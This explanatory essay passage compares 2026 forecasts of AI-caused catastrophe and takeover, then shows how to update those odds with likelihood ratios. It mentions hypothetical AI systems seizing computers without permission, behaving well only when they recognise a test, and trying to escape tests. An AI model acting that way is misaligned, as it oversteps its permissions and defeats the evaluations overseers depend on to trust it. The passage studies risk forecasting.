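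The most careful recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's estimates of the chance that, by 2100, AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert puts this chance at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by 2030 it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

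The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the panel's overall estimate as 5% and compares it with forecasts from four leading AI models, whose median on 10 September was 12.3%. One model had matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July, which is a reason to take such forecasts seriously. But a benchmark can score forecasts only on questions with known answers, and the models' inputs include the same published estimates that people have read.

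| Forecasters | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Same | 2100 | 12% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
| Attendees of a summit on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
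| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 5% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | Same | 2100 | 12.3% |

The 59 people in the summit row were leaders in work on existential risk, so their high figure partly reflects who attended. One of them put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

The thresholds for catastrophe vary as much as the forecasters do. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged in late 2025 that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance by 2030 of a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The expert panel's estimate for 2030 was 0.3%, but its threshold was more than 800 million deaths.

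Individual researchers gave much higher numbers in the autumn of 2026. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two more estimates of extinction. Geoffrey Irving puts the chance at about 50%, with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris as giving a "maybe 20%" chance that AI disrupts ordinary life within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war.

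Shendruk objects that no data support such figures. The objection is fair if readers treat the figures as measurements, but they still show what informed people believe, as long as each is quoted with its event and date. Some researchers avoid numbers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. That is close to takeover, but it doesn't cover how many people would die.

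Shlegeris has also put the chance of takeover itself at about 35% within ten years. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who guesses that humans would eventually die out after about a quarter of takeovers. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of a takeover in that period that eventually leads to human extinction.

### Weighing a weak base rate against evidence about AI

A forecaster who thinks the war count is slightly relevant can discount it before using it. Suppose that, without the count, someone would put the chance of war in a contest at 30%, and thinks there is a one in four chance that Harvard's 75% applies to AI. The combined war rate is

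$$0.25\times0.75+0.75\times0.30\approx 41\%.$$

With the earlier values for the other three numbers, this raises the chance of takeover from 7.2% to about 7.7%.

New evidence about AI systems is easier to combine with this starting point in the form of odds. A probability $p$ corresponds to odds of $p/(1-p)$, so 8% is 0.08/0.92, or about 0.087. Bayes's rule then takes a simple form:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{evidence}\mid\text{takeover})}{\Pr(\text{evidence}\mid\text{no takeover})}.$$

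The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the evidence is in a world heading for takeover than in one that is not.

Suppose researchers give a new AI system an opportunity to take control of computers it has no permission to use, and a system would do so in 60% of worlds heading for takeover and 20% of the others. If the system takes the opportunity, the likelihood ratio is 3, the odds of takeover rise to 0.26, and the probability rises from 8% to 21%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.4/0.8, or one half, and the probability falls from 8% to 4%.

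Increasing the assumed war rate from 50% to 75% raises the takeover chance from 8% to 9%, the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.14. Increasing it from 17% to 75% is equivalent to a ratio of only about 1.4, so the choice of which wars to count affects the estimate less than the single imaginary test does.

Actual forecasts show a similar pattern. The four AI models' forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high on the assumption that AI capabilities would advance faster than expected over the next six months. At such low probabilities, this is about the same as a likelihood ratio of 1.4. The expert panel's estimate for 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. These forecasts are judgements, and they concern catastrophe rather than takeover, but they suggest that six months of news about AI can affect a forecast as much as the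 record of five centuries of wars.

The historical record will keep losing weight relative to evidence from AI systems, because it grows much more slowly. Harvard's researchers found about three transitions a century, whereas developers release new AI systems every few months and can test each one thousands of times. Two independent results that each have a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of takeover would multiply its odds by 9, moving someone who started at 8% to 44% and someone who started at 9% to 47%. Evidence with a combined ratio of 100 would instead move them to 90% and 91%.

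Evidence about AI is easy to overcount, however. If ten laboratories see the same bad behaviour in systems trained by similar methods, their results are not independent, and multiplying ten likelihood ratios of 3 as if they were would wrongly raise the odds tens of thousands of times. Good behaviour can also be weaker evidence than it seems. A system that wanted power and recognised a test would behave well during it. Passing would then be nearly as common in dangerous worlds as in safe ones, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

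People also disagree about the ratios. One forecaster may see a system's attempt to escape from a test as a sign of what stronger systems will do, while another sees it as an ordinary software fault that engineers will fix. They can at least write down their ratios before the result is known, so neither can decide afterwards that the evidence never mattered.
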